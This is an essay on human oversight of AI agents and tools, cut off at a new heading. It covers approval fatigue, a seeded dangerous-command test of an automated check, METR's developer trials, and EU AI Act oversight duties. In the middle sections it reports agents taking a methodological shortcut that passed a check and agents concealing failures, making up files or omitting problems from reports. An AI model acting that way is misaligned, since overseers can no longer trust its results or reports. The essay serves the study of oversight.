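Some people are unsure whether their agent needs permission to act. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes interviews at a software company where ten staff answered a question about this. Three said their agent needed approval, one said it worked unsupervised, two said it did not carry out actions, and four didn't know.

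### What permission requests catch

When an AI agent asks permission before each risky action, people can tire of the requests and stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect supervisor would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were bad, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans they see. A plan concerns what the developer wants, which the developer knows well, while a permission request may contain only a technical command. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they found no error in it.

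Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. This is a *seeded error*, a known mistake planted to see whether the supervisor notices it. Approving the request did no harm, because the researchers had changed only the on-screen text. They then ran the same commands through Anthropic's automated check, a program that blocks actions it classes as dangerous.

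| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised that only to 89.6%. The testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

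Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them, but they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic also reports only the share of dangerous commands caught, not the rate of false alarms, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones and be useless. It mentions that the check blocked something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

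Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen which to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its subscription plans, and many of these users would otherwise have had no review.

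### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's February study found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of *turns* (the stretches of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for new users.

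Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. That would be a sensible use of attention, and it fits what some developers say about their work. But some of the increase in interruptions would happen even if nobody watched more closely, because people who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse a bad action when asked and can stop it only by interrupting.

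Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. They supplied missing technical information or a correction in 32% of interruptions, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and users already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. An AI model sorted these reasons, so the shares are approximate. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

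Neither trend shows whether oversight improved. To find out, Anthropic would need to know what share of the agent's wrong actions users stopped, as in the test with dangerous commands. The testers caught so few of those commands that a user who stops approving each one may lose little protection. More interruptions would mean better oversight only if they came at the right moments.

The agent can also stop to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This can help a supervisor who isn't watching, but only with problems that the agent recognises. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

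### Experts who misjudged the benefit

Experienced developers can be wrong about whether an AI tool saves them time. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, but the developers afterwards estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

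The slowdown was found with AI tools from early 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers took part again and were an estimated 18% faster with AI, while the newly recruited developers were an estimated 4% faster. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a small slowdown.

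METR thinks the real benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most.

METR still warns that developers' estimates of their own speed can be quite unreliable. Speed is also only part of the benefit, because people may use AI for useful work they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers in a separate survey how much more value they created with AI.

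Developers who misjudge time may still catch errors, but they decide how much to delegate partly by how well they think the agent has done. The first trial showed that this judgment could be badly wrong, even among experts working on code they knew. Nobody has repeated the comparison in a way that shows whether developers now judge their agents more accurately.

### People who are new to agents

Agents are also spreading to people with no background in software. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most used chatbots often, but none had experience with agents. Each tried two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They had 20 minutes per task and thought aloud as they worked.

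Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and were impressed with the agents. Shome and colleagues nevertheless identified five barriers:

- The agents' abilities did not match participants' mental models of them.
- Participants had to trust the agents without first seeing good reason to.
- The agents did not adapt to the different ways in which people like to collaborate.
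- Participants had to deal with an overwhelming amount of communication.
- The agents were poor at monitoring their own understanding and progress, which made them hard to work with.

Experience with chatbots evidently didn't prepare people to direct an agent. The barriers also appeared on tasks the agents could do, so a more capable model would not necessarily remove them. Shome and colleagues had no comparison group without agents, and both products may have changed since, so the experiment can't show how well people would manage today.

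Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked its output at least some of the time, for example against other websites.

This survey was about generative AI in general, and it measured what people say they do. People can catch a false fact by comparing an answer with a website, but they can't check that way whether an agent changed the right file or kept to a holiday budget. For that, a supervisor needs a record of what the agent did and has to know what to look for in it.

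### The right number by the wrong method

An agent's mistake can go unnoticed even when its result is correct. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, the agent had data on how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a small light was on or off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group.

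The agent passed because its final figures fell within the permitted margin. When the researchers checked its method, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong." In another recording, the chosen fly might be unusually fast, and the same shortcut would give a false result that looked just as tidy.

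Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher had a quick way to check the data. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines showing their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

That check would miss a subtler mistake the researcher also described. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while another language, MATLAB, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. Someone who knows how flies walk could spot a large error in the graph, but to suspect this one they would also need to know which languages the agent had used.

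Passi and Singh conclude from this fieldwork that overseeing an agent takes knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention. They argue that companies put most effort into intervention, such as pause buttons and confirmation requests, and too little into knowledge and observation, which help supervisors tell when to intervene.

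The laboratory's team had unusually good conditions for finding mistakes because they designed the tasks, knew the accepted method and examined the records after the agent had finished. Passi and Singh don't report how often agents took such shortcuts, so the fly example shows what a check of the final answer can miss, but not how common the problem is.

### Omissions in agents' reports

Most supervisors read an agent's final report more closely than its log, so they rely on the agent to mention anything that went wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research showing that agents can conceal failures, for example by presenting results they have no evidence for, replacing an unavailable source with another, or making up a file.

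An agent may also leave a problem out of its report, which can be harder to notice than a false statement. Suppose an agent has to total a year's sales from 12 monthly files and one is missing. If the agent doesn't mention this, its report may contain only correct sums and still give the wrong total for the year. To catch the error, the supervisor would have to know how many files there should be and ask how many the agent had read.

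Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a deliberately deleted file, to see whether it reports that it can't. Providers might reduce omissions by adding instructions to a product, such as telling the agent to list every file it could not open. The same model could then report obstacles more reliably in one product than in another, so a supervisor who trusts its reports in one product couldn't assume they would be as complete elsewhere.

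### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that current agents weaken the people who supervise them: "oversight degrades the overseer." A supervisor has to remember the goal, follow the plan, assess each action and foresee its consequences, all as fast as the agent works. This is tiring, so people begin to approve actions without much thought. Because they also do less of the work themselves, they gradually lose the skill they need to judge it, as Bainbridge described in automated plants.

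Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could then affect the agents, because companies may use people's approvals to evaluate and train their models. A tired supervisor tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose confident summaries discourage careful reading. This could happen without anyone intending it if a company treated approval as a sign of good work.

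The testers in Anthropic's experiment got worse during a session, but that shows short-term tiredness or boredom, from which people can recover. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting harm comes largely from research into other uses of AI and from people's accounts of their own experience. They present the effect on training as a possibility and give no example of an agent that has gone through the whole cycle. The high approval rate does support one part of their argument, because a company would learn very little about which actions were good from a signal that is positive 97% of the time.

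Better interfaces, tests and automated checks could make up for people's limits. Anthropic's automated check, for example, blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long the session lasted. Better displays could draw attention to the few decisions that need a person, instead of showing everything the agent does. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, along with reviewing related changes together, but they argue that a clearer explanation still needs an attentive reader and that a display can't give people expertise they lack.

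The reply works best where someone can state in advance what would be wrong. A program can detect a command that deletes a database, whatever the project is. It would not have flagged the use of one fly's data, because that wasn't dangerous and the answer was within the permitted margin. Now that the laboratory's staff know about this shortcut, they could test for it by, for example, changing one fly's data and checking that the group average changes too. But somebody has to discover a problem like this before anyone can write a test for it.

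Automated checks may also leave people with more to review. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its automated check complete about 25% more *pull requests* (sets of changes that a developer submits for merging). If those customers spend the same total time on review, each pull request gets about a fifth less time.

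## What do laws and official rules require supervisors to understand?

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed legal rules on what people who oversee AI should be able to understand. It places duties on the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it, and relies on them to pass knowledge on to the supervisor. It doesn't test supervisors or set a pass mark for them.

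Most of these duties cover only *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications or assessing who can receive public benefits. Annex I lists EU product laws, and an AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of such a product. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a page of questions and answers, gives AI-based medical software as an example. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

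### From the provider to the supervisor

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use. They must state the system's purpose, the accuracy that the provider found in testing and that the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also cover the oversight measures and any necessary maintenance, including software updates. They must give the system's performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate". The provider addresses the instructions to the deployer, so they could reach a hospital's digital team without reaching the staff who supervise the tool.

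Article 14 is about design. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
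- stop it safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 14 requires the provider to make all of this possible, but it doesn't require the supervisor to understand anything. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control.

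Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must follow the instructions when monitoring the system, and must keep the automatic logs it controls, normally for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

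Together these articles cover parts of all three kinds of knowledge. The provider should supply system knowledge and some reliability knowledge through the instructions and the design. Task knowledge falls under the "competence" that the deployer has to look for, but the Act doesn't set a required level of competence or a way to check it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the duties for high-risk systems the law's most consequential change. Article 14 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

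The Omnibus also weakened Article 4 on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems, including chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the old and new texts together.

| | Before July 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy |
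| Level required | "Sufficient" | No duty to guarantee any specific level for any individual |
| Help from officials | None mentioned in Article 4 | The Commission must publish practical examples, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations |

Under both versions, organisations must take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. The preamble to the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

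In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises organisations to document their training, since a lack of literacy could count as a breach of their duty of care if someone comes to harm. It adds that the Act does not require standardised courses or certificates. Even the old version did not require employers to measure what their staff knew, according to the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which was written when that version applied.

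The change matters less for supervisors of high-risk systems than for other staff. The think tank interface points out that organisations that deploy such systems will still have to maintain human oversight and train the people who operate them. Until those duties apply, Article 4 is the Act's main rule on what staff should know. A general course on AI may be enough to comply with it, but the evidence that such courses help people catch errors is weak.

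Deployers also have little official guidance on how to organise oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, with guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers to follow later. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for the technical standards that would spell out the requirements. In November 2026, McClune complained in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how to do the overseer's job or who the overseer is. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, does cover Article 14, but a national agency's advice doesn't settle what the rules mean across the EU.

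### A hospital buys a diagnostic tool

Suppose a European hospital buys a tool that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, and the tool counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Once all the duties apply, the information should move as follows.

| From | To | What they must provide | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Hospital | Instructions with the tool's purpose, tested accuracy and known limits | 13 |
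| Provider | The doctor assigned to oversee the tool | A design that lets the doctor understand, interpret, override and stop it | 14 |
| Hospital | The same doctor | Any training the doctor needs, authority and support | 26 |
| Hospital | Provider and authorities | Reports of risks and serious incidents | 26 |
| Provider and hospital | Their own staff | Measures to support AI literacy | 4 |

The hospital decides whom to assign to oversee the tool. It might choose the senior radiologist who audits finished reports, and treat the emergency doctors who see the tool's marks at night as ordinary users. Articles 14 and 26 would then ensure that the senior radiologist has knowledge and authority, while the emergency doctors might get only general AI training.

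Even a doctor officially assigned to oversee the tool might not know how reliable it is. Suppose the instructions correctly state that the tool finds 95% of bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of clear scans. The provider tested it on 1,000 scans, half of which showed bleeding, but at the hospital only 40 scans in 1,000 do.

| | Provider's test | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 500 | 40 |
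| Bleeds found | 475 | 38 |
| Bleeds missed | 25 | 2 |
| Clear scans wrongly flagged | 25 | 48 |
| Share of flags that are false | 5% | 56% |

The tool works equally well in both places, but more than half of its flags at the hospital are false. A doctor who has read "95%" and doesn't know how the provider chose its test scans could easily give a flag too much weight. The instructions only have to describe the test data "when appropriate", so the provider might leave out the mix of scans.

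The tool may also be less accurate at the hospital. If the provider never tested the tool on images from a scanner as old as the hospital's, it may not know that the tool misses more bleeds on them. Article 13 covers foreseeable problems as well as known ones, so a regulator might argue that the provider should have foreseen this one, but probably only after someone had noticed the missed bleeds.

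The hospital has to monitor the tool, but doing so won't necessarily reveal them. It has to follow the instructions when monitoring, and if those don't require it to compare the tool's outputs with patients' final diagnoses, it could arguably comply by checking that the software runs normally. The logs might show what the tool reported about each scan but not whether the patient was bleeding. None of the four articles expressly requires anyone to work out the tool's error rate at this hospital and give it to the doctor.

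Medical devices may also be subject to fewer requirements than other high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows a new clause that allows some of the Act's requirements to be limited where product law already protects people at least as well. The clause covers Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which products and requirements are affected, and it must not reduce the overall level of protection.

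### Rules outside the AI Act

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities say that this person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, must consider all the relevant data, and must do more than make a token gesture.

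In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee make the final decision to refuse a loan if that employee nearly always follows the score.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows fully automated decisions in more cases than before if people can contest them and have a person intervene, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act doesn't list what the person involved in a decision has to know.

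In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, keep monitoring it, and train its operators to interpret its output and manage the risks. These rules apply to hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, but not to private hospitals or to Allegheny County's child welfare hotline, which isn't a federal service.

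The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the wording closest to the AI Act's. It says states should train personnel who use AI systems, or approve their use, to sufficiently understand the systems' capabilities and limitations. The training should also reduce the risk of automation bias. Because the declaration covers people who approve a system's use, it applies to senior commanders as well as operators. But it isn't legally binding. A reviewer could also understand a targeting system's general limits without knowing that the records on the school in Minab were years out of date.

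### Green's case against oversight rules

Requirements like these may do harm if supervisors can't meet them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack. Research suggests that people are poor at judging an algorithm's output, and that training and explanations don't reliably help.

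Green's second claim, which builds on the first, is that requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool look acceptable. A government that adopts a controversial algorithm can answer critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If that person can't catch the errors, the rule gives the public a false sense of security, and the agency and the supplier have less reason to fix the tool or ask whether they should use it at all. Green would instead have agencies show that oversight works before they adopt a tool.

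The claim about people's abilities is too sweeping. Sterz and colleagues take Green's criticism seriously, but they describe the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators did identify a system's errors. One case is the Allegheny call screeners, but their ability to tell wrong scores from right ones was modest, so the example doesn't show that a government could safely rely on that ability.

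Evidence for the second claim, that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable, is harder to find. To test it directly, researchers would have to know which tools governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight. An agency might have bought the same tool anyway and used it without a supervisor, which could have been worse. The claim is still plausible because agencies do defend their tools this way, and a promise of oversight costs far less than a better tool.

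How well Green's argument applies depends on what legal advantage an organisation gains by adding a person. Under the GDPR, a person's involvement can exempt a decision from the restrictions on automated decisions, so a company has a reason to add someone even if they contribute little. The SCHUFA ruling limits this option. The AI Act doesn't offer the same advantage. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, and that oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must also meet separate requirements on accuracy and data quality, so it can't lawfully offer a supervisor as a substitute for a sound tool.

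### Who gets the blame

Oversight rules can also affect who is blamed after an accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. As a *moral crumple zone*, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if they had little control over what it did.

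Elish's examples include the crash of Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At Three Mile Island, the operators had the authority to act but lacked the information they needed. A light on the control panel led them to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

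The hospital doctor could be in a similar position. If the tool misses a bleed on a scan from the old scanner, the hospital can show that the doctor had training, approved the result and could have overridden the tool. Everyone further up the chain may have met their duties. Sterz and colleagues wouldn't hold the doctor morally responsible, but a court or an employer might. Elish's cases don't show how often investigators misplace blame this way, and sometimes the operator was careless.

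### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

The AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that the Act's approach to this bias will work. Article 14 requires the provider to enable supervisors to remain aware of the bias, but it doesn't directly require anyone to reduce it.

Laux and Ruschemeier also object to how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but people rely too much on machines partly because of their working conditions, which the deployer controls. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't give a radiologist fewer scans to read. Article 26 does require the deployer to provide support, which could include enough time, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

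The rule would also be hard to enforce. A regulator can check whether the warning appeared, but it is hard to tell whether a doctor who accepted a wrong output trusted the tool too much or made a reasonable judgement on a difficult scan. Awareness also doesn't reliably change what people do. In a European Commission experiment, recruiters and bankers followed a biased AI as often as others followed a fair one, despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier recommend that the Act's technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI, and that both providers and deployers be accountable for automation bias.

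### What the duties add

Even if supervisors miss many errors, the AI Act's duties could improve conditions in several of the workplaces described earlier. In the US housing study, outreach workers felt discouraged from questioning scores, and the developers had told the workers' manager not to ask how the algorithm worked. A European agency with a high-risk system would have to give its overseers the authority to set a score aside, and discouraging them from using that authority would be hard to reconcile with this duty. Under Article 13, a provider would have to explain a system's purpose, accuracy and limits without being asked, although it could probably still keep the exact formula secret.

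The records could also protect supervisors from unfair blame. If the hospital's doctor misses a bleed, the instructions will show whether the provider warned about old scanners, and the logs may show how the tool behaved on earlier scans. Investigators used similar evidence to work out when the Patriot Project Office learned of the clock error and what it told the crews. Without such evidence, an inquiry might establish little more than that the doctor approved the result. But the hospital and the provider hold most of these records, so the doctor may need a regulator or a court to obtain them.

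The duties do more to ensure that supervisors have authority over a tool than that they understand it. A regulator can check whether a doctor has the power to override the tool by reading the hospital's procedures and asking the staff. To check whether the doctor can recognise a wrong output, the regulator would need to know how many the doctor has caught and how many they have missed, but the rules don't require training records or logs to include those numbers.

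## How can oversight work when supervisors have only partial knowledge?

Even if no rule requires it, a hospital can count how many wrong outputs its doctors catch and how many they miss. If they miss too many, the hospital can teach them the particular facts they lack, or rearrange the work so that they don't need those facts, without having to turn them into engineers.

### Dividing the work

A supervisor working alone sees too few outcomes to notice that a tool's error rate has doubled, but a team that pools the outcomes of 100 supervisors can notice within a month. An organisation can therefore make a central team responsible for detecting whether a tool is getting worse, and leave single cases to frontline staff, who still need to understand the task.

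Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the *real-time* layer correct individual outputs as they appear. People in the *systemic* layer study many outputs together and can retrain or redesign the system. Officers in the *compliance* layer check that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties.

One example is air traffic control, where software predicts the paths of aircraft, warns of collisions and recommends ways to avoid them. A controller compares these outputs with the radar and with pilots' reports. The controller can accept, change or reject a recommendation, or switch off a function and work manually. Experienced controllers also look for errors that colleagues in different parts of the airspace have in common. Safety engineers trace the causes and turn the controllers' complaints into technical specifications, and developers analyse logs of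 accepted and rejected recommendations. A software change often has to run in simulation for several weeks without incident before controllers use it.

Under this arrangement, a controller who rejects a bad prediction doesn't need to know whether a wrong wind estimate caused it, because an engineer can find out from the log. But Gaube and colleagues wrote the example to try out a template for documenting oversight, and did not observe a control room or measure how many errors the layers catch. Air traffic control also has advantages that a benefits office may lack, including highly trained staff, complete logs and basic backup systems for landing every aircraft if the main ones fail.

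In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) tracked how often staff at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, overrode about 1,500 pop-up warnings over six months. Eleven of the warnings accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and overrides of three had risen sharply. The warnings used fixed rules rather than AI, but a central team has much the same difficulty monitoring either.

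One of those three warned staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. The central team could see from the data that overrides had jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, but not why. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers then revealed several causes, including that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time. The central team needed people who knew the wards to explain the jump.

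Counting overrides also can't reveal an alert that never appears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found that faults in hospital decision-support software are common and often last a long time, and that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. Software upgrades and accidental edits to the rules were among the causes. A central team therefore has to track how often a tool raises alerts as well as how often staff reject them.

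Even that may not be enough if the tool slowly begins to miss more cases, since alarms could also fall gradually because patients are healthier. To tell the difference, the team needs outcomes for a random sample of the cases the tool did not flag. A hospital could ask a radiologist to reread some old scans. A child welfare agency would have to visit families it had no other reason to investigate, which is expensive and intrusive.

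### Moving knowledge in both directions

A central team's findings help supervisors only if supervisors receive them in a form they can use. The Patriot Project Office warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. A central team could send radiologists a more useful notice, telling them, for example, that since March the tool has missed 6 of 40 bleeds on scans from the old scanner, compared with 4 of 200 on scans from the others.

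People may keep believing the figures after they stop being true, as the physicians in the heart-sound experiment probably did. The team should date each notice and withdraw it when the tool or the patients change.

Frontline staff are also an important source of information about faults. Researchers at Partners HealthCare, a US hospital group, collected 68 cases of faulty alerts from American institutions. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, these were most often discovered through user reports, for instance to a help desk. Five were found only because a student researcher reviewing overrides happened to read the comments doctors had typed. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) then studied whether hospitals could find faults by deliberately reading such comments.

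Many override forms collect almost no useful information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for 43.3%, which gives no information about the alert. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "CCCC", leaving about one meaningful comment per thousand overrides.

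Asking for a reason for every override probably encourages this. An organisation might learn more by asking about one override in fifty, chosen at random, and telling the person how it used the answer. Otherwise staff may give up on the form, as a few of Allegheny's call screeners did.

Somebody also has to turn a complaint such as "this score is ridiculous" into a question that an engineer can test, then turn the result into advice for staff. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* calls people who can translate between technical and public institutions "bridge actors" and says there are too few of them. Intelligence officers in the Dutch police had a similar job and ended up replacing the predictions with their own judgement. An organisation can reduce the risk of this happening by letting supervisors see the tool's original output and engineers read what the staff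 wrote.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) goes beyond reporting channels and argues that the ability to oversee an AI system depends on relationships, so a professional can't simply acquire it in a course and apply it anywhere. Professionals develop this expertise by working with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people whose cases they decide.

Banks worries that AI will weaken the relationships between colleagues, because a precise-looking score or a convincing draft gives a professional less reason to ask someone else's opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did this. Relationships with developers matter because professionals can help to choose and correct data, and developers need to see how the work is done. Contact with the people affected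 matters too. In the US housing study, for example, one woman could not reach the county to update her record.

This account explains why training individuals may achieve little in an office where nobody can contact the developers. But it is theoretical, and the study of flattery concerned ordinary conversations with chatbots, which differ from supervising a risk score. Banks doesn't show how many more errors well-connected staff catch. Close colleagues can also pass on mistakes. If one call screener persuades the whole office that the type of allegation doesn't affect the score, everyone will misread the score in the same way.

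### Measuring supervisors with seeded errors

Reports and override counts cover only problems that someone noticed. To estimate how many a supervisor misses, an organisation can plant errors. Airports do this with baggage screeners. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that it was a test.

*Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), proposes something similar for people who review AI decisions. In "mystery shopping" exercises, an organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among a coding agent's permission requests.

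If a hospital plants 100 wrong AI outputs in a radiologist's work over several months and the radiologist catches 60, the measured hit rate is 60%. Another 100 errors might give a slightly different result. The usual margin of error for a proportion is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the proportion caught and *n* is the number planted. Here it is about 10 percentage points, so the radiologist's true hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%.

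| Errors planted | Errors caught | Measured hit rate | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 60% | 19 points |
| 100 | 60 | 60% | 10 points |
| 400 | 240 | 60% | 5 points |

The hospital couldn't reliably tell a good radiologist from a mediocre one with only 25 planted errors per radiologist. It could still learn about the department as a whole by planting 20 errors for each of 20 radiologists, 400 in total.

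The hospital also needs to know how often the radiologist rejects correct outputs. Suppose the tool makes yes-or-no decisions and is wrong 5% of the time. A radiologist who catches 60% of the wrong outputs reduces total errors only if they reject fewer than about 3.2% of the correct ones. If the radiologist rejects 3 of 100 correct outputs, the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 8%. Even with 30 of 1,000, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. Showing that a supervisor improves on an accurate tool therefore takes far more data than showing that the supervisor catches some errors.

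Planting errors can also overstate how well staff catch real ones. If a tool makes one error in 1,000 outputs and the hospital plants ten more among them, errors become 11 times as common, and people tend to look harder when they find errors more often. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors, and the hospital can plant only the kinds it has thought of.

The hospital must also make sure that a planted error can't harm anyone. It could use old scans under an invented name, or have the software withdraw the output as soon as the doctor accepts it. Managers should be wary of using the results to punish individuals, because frightened staff may reject more outputs, whether right or wrong. The results may be more useful for choosing between ways of organising the work. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues suggest comparing designs, such as two versions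 of an interface, by how many wrong outputs people detect and override.

### Adding a second reviewer

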